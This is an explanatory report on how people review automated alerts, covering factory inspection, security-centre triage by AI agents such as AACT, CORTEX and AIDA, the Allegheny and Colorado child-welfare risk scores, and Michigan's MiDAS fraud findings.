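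Eye-tracking at Silverline showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. This reduced their visual workload but also gave them fewer chances to notice a defect the camera had missed, so the benefit depends on how reliably the camera finds defects.

At Ford, the system that tests finished transmissions flags about 0.5% of them, and the company has judged whether individual flags were worthwhile. Five of the transmissions in *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* suggest that a flag is more likely to be worthwhile when the abnormal results span more than one test phase. The three with abnormal results in two or more phases were worth flagging, and the two with an abnormal result in only one phase were not. Five transmissions are too few to support a rule, but an inspector could easily check the idea against a longer list.

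### What a shift supervisor can add

Detectors also flag unusual things that people have done on purpose. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested a range of detectors on data from the French power company EDF. Many of them produced the same false positives, two of which coincided with scheduled shutdowns of a reactor. Agreement among the models did not prevent these errors, because none of them had the maintenance calendar. Anyone who had it could have dismissed both alerts in a few seconds.

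A third shared alert is harder to classify. It came when high river flow and then a very high tide had created ideal conditions for clogging. The researchers scored it as false because no emergency shutdown followed, but they suggest that staff may have acted early and prevented one. If so, the alert correctly warned of danger. Engineers who score alerts only by whether a failure followed will count some that helped staff prevent one as false.

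Start-ups and product changes have a similar effect to planned shutdowns. Temperatures climb, motors draw more current, and a limit suited to steady running may be wrong for half an hour. A supervisor also knows when a new batch of material arrived. If a camera begins to reject glass panels at 2:10 p.m. and the crew opened a new pallet at 2:05, the new glass may have a slightly different tint that the camera misclassifies as a flaw, or it may be bad glass. The supervisor knows to look at the new pallet first, but can't conclude from the timing that the panels are fine.

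Sensors can drift, so that a reading rises slowly while the machine stays the same. Someone who has worked beside that machine for years may know that one gauge always reads high in summer, and may recognise a grinding noise that no sensor records.

### One vibration reading in two situations

Suppose a roller in a paper machine normally vibrates at 2 millimetres per second, and an alert appears because its sensor now reads 6. (The figures in this example are invented.) In past records, one in five such alerts was a real bearing fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 4.

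In the first situation, the machine restarted an hour ago after a planned stop, and a cleaner moved a cable beside the roller. The reading jumped immediately on restart. A fitter holds a portable vibration meter against the bearing housing and gets a reading of 2.

In the second case, the machine has made the same paper at the same speed for three days, and nobody has worked near the roller. An operator mentions that it has been rumbling since breakfast. The fitter's portable meter reads 6, the same as the sensor.

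The meter result matters because it does not depend on the cable. Suppose it is high for 95% of real bearing faults and for 10% of false alerts, since the floor or a neighbouring machine occasionally shakes the roller. A high result then multiplies the odds of a fault by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), from 1 to 4 to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%. A normal result divides them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), to 1 to 72, or about 1.4%. The same reading of 6 on the control room screen therefore calls for a cable repair if the meter result is normal and probably for a new bearing if it is high.

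The operator's ears and the meter both respond to the same vibration, so once the meter has confirmed it, the rumble adds only a little evidence about the cause. The rumble is useful mainly because it began at breakfast, which indicates that the trouble started while the machine was running normally.

The planned stop doesn't rule out a fault either, because a fitter can install a bearing badly, and one normal reading on the portable meter may not rule one out. Löwenmark and colleagues show two recordings from a real roller whose analyst had seen signs of damage to a bearing's outer ring and written that the levels were low and someone should "keep watch". Sixteen days after that note, the recording looked much like one from a machine with no fault. A day later the signs were stronger, and the closest match in the records came from a different machine, eleven days before its analyst ordered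 a new bearing. Someone who had checked only on the sixteenth day could reasonably have called the original alert false.

### When experience makes a fault look normal

Knowing a machine well can also lead people to accept a fault because they have seen it so often. This happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, before the explosion on 11 December 2005. The gauge on one petrol tank had stuck 14 times since the end of August, according to the regulators' 2011 report. Supervisors sometimes cleared the problem by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again, a practice they called "stowing". They did not always record the sticking as a fault.

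On the night of the explosion, the gauge stuck again while the tank was filling. The level on the screen stayed flat, below the alarm points, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The supervisors had managed to get the gauge moving again each time before, which made a broken safety device feel like an ordinary nuisance. Their workaround didn't help that night because nobody noticed the flat line.

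With a learned system, a mistake of this kind can have effects after the shift ends. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, experts confirm or reject alerts, and the record of their decisions helps adapt a general model to their site. This is a sensible way to teach the model about start-ups and scheduled work. But if the experts repeatedly reject the early signs of a real fault because the machine "always does that", they will have labelled the fault as normal, and a model trained on those labels may stop raising the alert.

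## Security alerts, and AI that sorts them before people do

Some computer security teams train AI on their analysts' past decisions and let it close alerts before anyone looks at them. These analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, often around the clock. Detection tools raise an alert when traffic, a file or a login matches a rule or looks unusual. A central system collects the alerts and other records, and combines those that seem related.

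Junior analysts then triage the alerts, closing each one or escalating it to more experienced colleagues for investigation. The shift lead or another senior person settles the doubtful cases. At one company, an analyst would turn round and ask the manager sitting three feet away. An outside firm that monitors many customers has a harder job, because it may not know their networks well and usually has to leave the response to them. Staff at such firms told researchers that analysts tend to report too much, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines.

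A needless escalation takes up some of a senior analyst's time, but a wrongly closed alert may never get a second look, so an attacker can carry on undisturbed.

### What "99% false positives" means

The claim that 99% of security alerts are false is often repeated. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI triage, cites it as an empirical finding. The figure comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

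The 99% is one interviewee's estimate for one centre. The interviewee, a lead analyst, said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them. The estimate means a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1%, not a false-positive rate of 99%. Other practitioners' figures varied widely. One said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

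Alahmadi and colleagues argue that most of these false alerts are benign triggers, legitimate activity that matches a rule. One customer sold a piece of furniture that the interviewee thought was a drop-leaf table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts could not switch off the rule without losing its warnings of real attacks.

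Analysts often need information from outside the alert to recognise a benign trigger. One centre saw a surge of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. An analyst who had been misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays now checks customers' working hours first. The claim that benign triggers cause most false alerts is based on interviewees' impressions, but the count at the American supercomputing centre also suggests that they are very common. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts unless it also had this local information.

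### Alerts that nobody acts on

Security software vendors publish dramatic figures on ignored alerts. Prasetya, in *Agentic SOC in 2026*, repeats a figure from one vendor, Vectra, that 63% of alerts go unaddressed. Such figures need caution because the vendor sells a remedy and survey respondents may be guessing. An "unaddressed" alert could also be one that staff suppressed on purpose. Estimates of the share of alerts that are false vary widely. Wei and colleagues cite industry reports of 40–45%, while Prasetya gives a range of 80–95% for alerts that are noise.

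It is still plausible that many alerts go uninvestigated. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, also a vendor's survey, reports medians of about 100 alerts a day and about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. Investigating all 100 would take 75 hours, the full working day of more than nine analysts. In the same survey, 18% of centres had fewer than five full-time analysts.

People may fail to act on an alert even after someone reads and escalates it. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a $1.6 million detection system that Target had installed months earlier found the malware and raised an alarm. The company's security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malicious file automatically,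 but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and note that many centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. Nobody at Target acted on an alert that reviewers had correctly escalated, whereas people at Kenwood High School acted on one that reviewers had correctly cancelled. Better triage in Bangalore would not have helped Target unless the Minneapolis team trusted the result.

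### Learning from analysts' past decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. The system first sorts alerts into categories by the behaviour they report. For each new alert, it then calculates how often analysts investigated other alerts in the same category, or involving the same user or machine, over the past day, week and month. It calculates all these rates for the customer concerned, and the category rates across all customers as well.

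A learned model combines these rates with other details, such as how long ago the customer last had an alert of this kind, and produces a score. If the score is below a threshold, the system closes the alert. Otherwise it ranks the alert and shows an analyst the main reasons for the score. For example, an alert about an unfamiliar login might get a low score at a company where analysts nearly always dismiss such alerts, but a high score if an analyst had just marked the same account as compromised.

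The researchers developed the system on 1.2 million alerts from six months of operation. Analysts had investigated about 13% of those alerts. In another six months of live use, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with an estimated miss rate of 1.36%. If about 13% of the live alerts also deserved investigation, the system would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700.

That number was probably not as bad as it sounds, because it amounted to less than one alert per customer per week, and in all but two cases the same security event produced other alerts that the system handled correctly. The system missed those two events entirely because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts.

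The larger uncertainty is what counts as a miss. Turcotte and colleagues count an alert as wrongly closed if an analyst would have investigated it. Many such alerts would have turned out to be harmless. But, like the plant models that learn from experts' feedback, the system could also learn from analysts to dismiss early signs of real trouble, and those closures would look correct. The researchers also tested the method on a public dataset of simulated attacks, where they knew which alerts the attacks had caused and didn't have to rely on analysts' opinions. It removed 95% of alerts from the queue and missed 9% of the malicious ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the data and thresholds differed.

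In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could seldom justify it correctly. A supervisor who asks an analyst why a similar alert was closed last month might therefore not get a reliable answer.

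### Agents that look for evidence

A newer approach uses language models, the technology behind chatbots, as agents that can search security records before classifying an alert. This could help with benign triggers, because an agent can look up facts that the alert does not contain.

CORTEX, the system that Wei and colleagues tested, divides the work among several agents. One reads the alert and decides which kinds of investigation it needs. Others carry out those investigations by querying logs and records of users and machines. For a suspicious login, an agent might check whether the same account had logged in from a place more than 500 miles away too recently for the person to have travelled between the two places. Another agent compares the findings and writes a report. If any investigation finds grounds to escalate, the alert goes to a person.

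Wei and colleagues used several thousand investigations from real companies. They reported a false-positive rate of 14.2% for CORTEX, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and processed nearly six times as much text. They tested it on past cases, so they did not measure any reduction in analysts' workload.

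The main results do not include a rate of missed threats either, although the researchers list it among their measures. Their definition of the false-positive rate is confusing, because they calculate it from alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action. Taken literally, those would be missed threats. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about how safely CORTEX could close alerts.

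### Tests of AI agents in 2026

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) tested five common types of AI agent on 1,247 alerts from an attack simulation, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. Each agent had to decide what to search for before closing or escalating an alert. Even the best agent missed 40.4% of the attack alerts by closing them.

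Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One agent, which searched repeatedly, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it may only mean that they looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Four of the five agents also retrieved less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one.

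Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. On review, one agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, mostly without finding new evidence.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that makes closing an alert harder. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, and a second agent, which cannot see the first one's private reasoning, challenges it. A judge decides between them or asks for more evidence. To close an alert, the judge needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

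| System and test | Alerts kept from analysts | Malicious or investigation-worthy alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| AACT, live at Sophos | 61% | 1.36% (judged by analysts) |
| AACT, public simulated attacks | 95% | 9.0% |
| CORTEX, past investigations | no figure | no figure |
| Best of five common agents, simulated attack | about 89% | 40.4% |
| AIDA, same simulated attack | 82% | 3.1% |

AIDA did much better than the other agents, which used the same language model, but the test was easier than real work in one respect. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, closed the rest, and missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents did not know this, so the test still shows how well they investigate, but a system like AACT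 might have learned the pattern from past decisions.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than in most real alert queues. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only 1 alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would give analysts about 120 false alerts for each real one. They would still have far fewer than 10,000 alerts to review.

Other tests show how much depends on the information a model receives. *CT0* (2026) tested a learned model on nearly 1.6 million alerts from simulated attacks. When staff had time to review only a quarter of the alert groups, the model selected for review just 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Ranking groups by the number of alerts in them selected 42.4%, and choosing at random would have selected about a quarter. The model evidently had too little information, since it received little more than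 the type of alert and a rough count.

Newer language models have done better on small sets of alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 100 alerts, half of them real. It was 97% accurate on another 35, but missed one of the five real attacks. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

### Results from working centres

Field results are more modest than the best test scores. The software company Elastic connected AI agents to the alerts in its own SOC. It found that the agents were right only about 60% of the time when they could see just the current alert and investigation records. According to Security Arsenal, accuracy later rose because the team gave the agents more context and structured feedback, not because it switched to a better model. This fits what the analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about needing to know the customer.

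Most centres still have people check the AI's work. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 security staff and managers in which 57% of teams using AI required a person to review every verdict. Only 30% let AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that 8% of 168 people surveyed at a cybersecurity trade show in June said they would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval.

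In fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral researchers worked as SOC analysts and introduced an AI agent that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Their colleagues could use it on real alerts during the last four months of the fieldwork. Analysts still had to close each case and take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI had given them wrong information, so the researchers expected few of them to accept its reports without checking.

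Checking a draft can still be quicker than starting from nothing. In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Both figures are self-reported, and faster investigations are an improvement only if the decisions are at least as good.

### When more human review lowers detection

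One simulation suggests that having people review every alert could let more attacks through. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled three AI-assisted detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Simulated analysts then review some of the flagged events, confirming 90% of the attacks they see and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless events.

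When analysts reviewed 12% of the alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and wrongly acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but the detection rate also fell, to 88.5%.

This happens because, in the model, the system acts automatically and successfully on every alert nobody reviews, so an unreviewed attack always counts as caught. Review can only lower that total, when an analyst mistakenly dismisses a real attack. With full review, detection is 98.4% multiplied by 90%, or 88.5%, the same kind of loss as in the factory example.

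The loss may be worth accepting. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events would include 200. Full review would miss about 17 more attacks than 12% review but prevent nearly 1,170 wrong actions against legitimate activity, about 68 for each extra miss. Whether that is a good trade depends on the automatic action. Asking a user to log in again is a minor nuisance, but shutting down a hospital's server could be worse than many attacks.

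The result also depends heavily on the assumption about unreviewed alerts. If nobody acted on them, reviewing 12% of alerts would detect only about 11% of attacks, while full review would still detect 88.5%. That assumption is closer to practice in the many centres that do not let AI act by itself.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing none or all. Their equations do not support this, because each extra alert reviewed changes detection and false alarms by the same amount as the one before. With fixed costs, the best choice would be to review either everything or nothing. A middle level could be best if analysts concentrated on the most doubtful alerts or became less accurate as their workload grew, but the simulation picks alerts at random and keeps accuracy constant. It also uses invented detectors and no data from a real centre, as the researchers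 acknowledge, so the exact figures should not guide staffing.

### Errors among the closed alerts

Supporters of AI triage plausibly argue that it gives analysts time for the difficult cases. Turcotte and colleagues point out that people mislabel more alerts as their workload grows, and report that Sophos's analysts notified customers of threats noticeably sooner after the company introduced the system. A team that can investigate only 30 of its 100 daily alerts already leaves 70 without a proper check. If AI chooses which 70 to leave better than chance or habit does, the team will miss fewer attacks.

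The opposing worry is that errors shift to the alerts AI closes, which nobody checks. Analysts soon notice when AI escalates too many harmless alerts, because they fill the queue, but a wrongly closed alert goes unnoticed until someone discovers the damage. In interviews with 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), staff who delegated more to language models said they had become less concerned about false positives and more concerned about the attacks they might miss by relying too much on AI.

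Both arguments can be right about the same centre. The practical question is whether the AI dismisses more real attacks than staff would have missed without it. Attacks are so rare that a low overall error rate does not answer this.

The threshold for closing alerts should also reflect the harm from a miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives a formula for setting it. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a harmless alert, staff should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being real. The paper simulated analysts' decisions and found that waiting for a confidence score of 70% substantially increased the number of missed attacks. Outside a simulation, a tired analyst could easily read "30% malicious" as permission to close the alert.

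Sophos tests its AI by having people check a sample of the alerts it dismisses, as Pfab and Rothering suggested for circuit boards. Sophos spreads the sample across alert categories so that common types do not crowd out rare ones. The 1.36% estimate comes from these checks. They also give the developers fresh human decisions for training, so that the model does not learn from its own closures.

The sample has to be large when attacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 closed alerts came from an attack, that would be about 190 of the roughly 1.9 million alerts that Sophos's system closed in six months. A random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 closed alerts and find no attacks. Sampling some categories more heavily can help if staff know where misses are likely or would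 do most harm.

The reviewers also need to be more accurate than the ordinary queue allows. If they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts, a sample of 10,000 would produce about 100 apparent misses and perhaps one real one, so a senior analyst would have to check their findings before anyone blamed the AI. Mixing the sampled alerts into the normal queue unmarked would be sensible, because a reviewer who knows that AI has already closed an alert may be more inclined to agree.

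An audit like this can still miss an attack that looks harmless to both the AI and the reviewer. Staff can find some of these by checking whether the AI closed earlier alerts about attacks that came to light in other ways. The two events that Sophos's system missed completely came to light only because someone reported them afterwards.

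## Risk flags in public agencies, with and without human review

Public agencies also use automated flags to help decide which families to investigate or which benefit claims are fraudulent. A false flag can send an investigator to a family's home or lead an agency to demand money that a claimant does not owe. It can also be hard to find out whether a flag was correct, because nobody can check whether a child would have come to harm in the way an engineer can open a bearing and look for damage.

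People had very different roles in two American systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning model scores reports about children, and staff decide whether to investigate. In Michigan, the MiDAS computer system made tens of thousands of fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, most without human review.

### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and runs the tool. It gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The first version,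 which the county used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that prediction because a repeat report did not necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect.

State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, which mostly concern neglect. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), these made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, and staff typically spend 30 to 60 minutes on a report. The model uses records from sources including child welfare, the county jail, and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. It does not use race, although the county acknowledges that some of its inputs are correlated with race.

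If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. A low-risk notice currently appears for scores of 12 or below when every child is at least 7, but a screener can still order an investigation without special approval. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the investigator's conclusions.

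The county tested the model on past reports. Half of the children whom the model rated as highest risk and whose families staff had investigated were in foster care within two years. By that measure the flag has a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 50%, much higher than most of the alerts described above. But removal does not measure harm directly, and it depends partly on the agency, because a judge is unlikely to remove a child whose family nobody has investigated. The county replies that removals are reasonably independent of the agency, since a judge decides and everyone involved has a lawyer.

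The county also compared the scores with hospital records. Children with the highest score, 20, were about 21 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt. The rates were 0.65% and 0.03%, so more than 99% of the children with a score of 20 had no such visit. The score is clearly related to risk, but a screener cannot use it to determine what will happen to a particular child.

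### When the screen showed the wrong score

A technical fault in the tool's first months let researchers see what staff did when the score was wrong. Some database queries returned zeros for information that was in a family's records, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those where staff had no choice.

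Staff paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for what the county then termed a "mandatory" investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also made many decisions that fitted the correct score better than the displayed one. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

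Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. So they were more likely to override a mistaken flag, but they still followed most of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since a family that should have scored 17 is very similar to one that scores 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates below the top range of scores.

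The screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, and the fault affected neither. If the tool had wrongly counted a parent's earlier contact with child welfare as zero, the screener could still read about that contact. Staff had also learned to assess these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well.

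The study does not show that anyone recognised a particular score as wrong. A screener who decided from the call and the records, and gave the score little weight, would have produced much the same pattern. This may not matter for catching errors, but such a screener would also gain little from the score when it was right.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own decision, they seldom changed the decision. They tended to explain the score away by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. Those explanations are often reasonable, but a worker who has misjudged a family could give the same ones.

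According to Allegheny County DHS, researchers who interviewed its screeners found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to work out what affected the score. Some felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. An approval rule can therefore preserve some false flags because overriding them takes effort. Supervisors still overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations in an early study that the county cites.

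### Racial disparities and human discretion

Critics of the tool worry that it repeats past discrimination. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that some families already face too much surveillance, and that this bias becomes part of systems such as Allegheny's. Families who rely on public services also leave more records for the model to use. For example, the county's data includes addiction treatment at public clinics but may omit treatment that parents pay for privately.

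In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected figures, for reports where staff had a choice, are:

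| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap with staff in charge was less than half what it would have been with the tool alone. The original analysis had put the gaps at 9 points with staff and 20 with the tool alone, so the main finding held after the correction. But the result on accuracy reversed. The tool alone had first appeared 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but was 2 points less accurate with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which was better.

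The hypothetical tool selects every child it rates as high risk for investigation. That is 58% of children, far more than staff investigated, which might explain part of its larger gap. But the mandatory flags alone covered 26% of children, fewer than staff investigated, and still had a gap of 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children). The tool's gap would therefore probably still have been larger than the staff's if it had selected the same share of children as they did.

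In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They argue that the useful comparison is with what staff did before they had the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop it, so they are not neutral, but their data cover a much longer period, with 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

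Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap then narrowed by about 3 points, mostly among high-risk reports, where the software selects an investigation by default. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. This was not a randomised comparison, and other changes at the time could have contributed. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues found a similar result for removals when they used abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, as a control group.

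The two findings are compatible. Staff using the tool treated Black and white families more equally than the tool alone would have, and probably more equally than staff did without it. The size of the second effect is less certain because the gap in the table hardly changed when staff began using the tool.

Unequal investigation rates may reflect differences in children's circumstances rather than bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. Before the tool was introduced, staff were still about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children. Screeners' decisions were also inconsistent. The county found that they had been dismissing a quarter of the highest-risk cases while investigating almost half of the lowest-risk ones, only 1% of which led to a removal.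 After the county introduced the tool, racial gaps varied less among screeners.

Overrides can reintroduce the same biases. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in jailing. They did not find a comparable difference in Allegheny, but an agency can learn whether its own overrides differ by group only by recording who overrides which flags and comparing the results across groups.

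The county still uses the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and has revised the model several times. The revisions may not all have improved the choice of families. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that under the second version staff investigated more high-risk children, but the share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The county changed its policies at the same time, and acceptance also fell among abuse reports, so the model may not be responsible.

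### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies measured whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?*, using a similar tool in a large Colorado county that Allegheny's review of the research identifies as Larimer County. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A computer randomly selected the households for which staff could see the score, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

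About five social workers, including a supervisor, discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account, and staff were trained in what this meant. For example, a child with no history might get a score of 1 even if the caller had described clear sexual abuse, which state law required the team to investigate. Teams did not have to consult the score, but according to their notes they did so in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

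Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 3 fewer for every 100 children. On its own, this result is not strong evidence (p = 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect). Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool, a small difference but with stronger evidence behind it (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Other methods of combining them gave similar results, though one was weaker (p = 0.10).

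The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about as many families with it as without it, and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. But they investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk and fewer of those in better health. Their notes suggest that, with the score already summarising the family's history, they spent more of the discussion on what had changed and on the new allegation. How often staff overrule a tool is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

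Teams may have treated Black families more harshly when they could not see the score. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see it investigated the two groups at similar rates. But only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Reductions in the gaps in harm between groups were not statistically significant.

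Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to rely on modelling for this because the law did not allow them to let the tool decide. The trial also belongs to a research programme led partly by Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool. Even so, it is the best evidence here that a risk score can help people make better decisions, because a computer, not the staff, selected which families had a score.

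### How MiDAS turned mismatched records into fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find benefit fraud. Published accounts describe a program that compared records and do not mention machine learning. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it could issue a finding of fraud against the claimant and impose a penalty without involving any staff.

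One common discrepancy arose because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Claimants reported their work week by week, but employers reported only a quarterly total, which the agency divided evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer would report $6,500, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week she was unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

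Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press showed another cause, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A fault in importing data into the $47 million system meant it often accused people without all the information it needed. One mistake could also produce several accusations. Gray, a professor who had reported his concerns to the Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send a claimant five or six eligibility notices where staff would once have sent one, followed by a fraud finding for each.

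Even a genuine overpayment does not prove fraud, because the claimant may have made an honest mistake. In most of the findings that the agency later reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. The system had correctly flagged a problem with the payment, much as a security rule can correctly match harmless activity, but someone still had to find out why the overpayment had happened.

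### The error rates, with and without staff

The state's first review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and it overturned 93% of them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that figure, which later accounts often apply to the whole system. The final review was larger and found a somewhat lower rate. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the findings that staff had worked on:

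| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These reversal rates correspond to PPVs of 15% and 56%. The review did not look for fraud that the system had missed.

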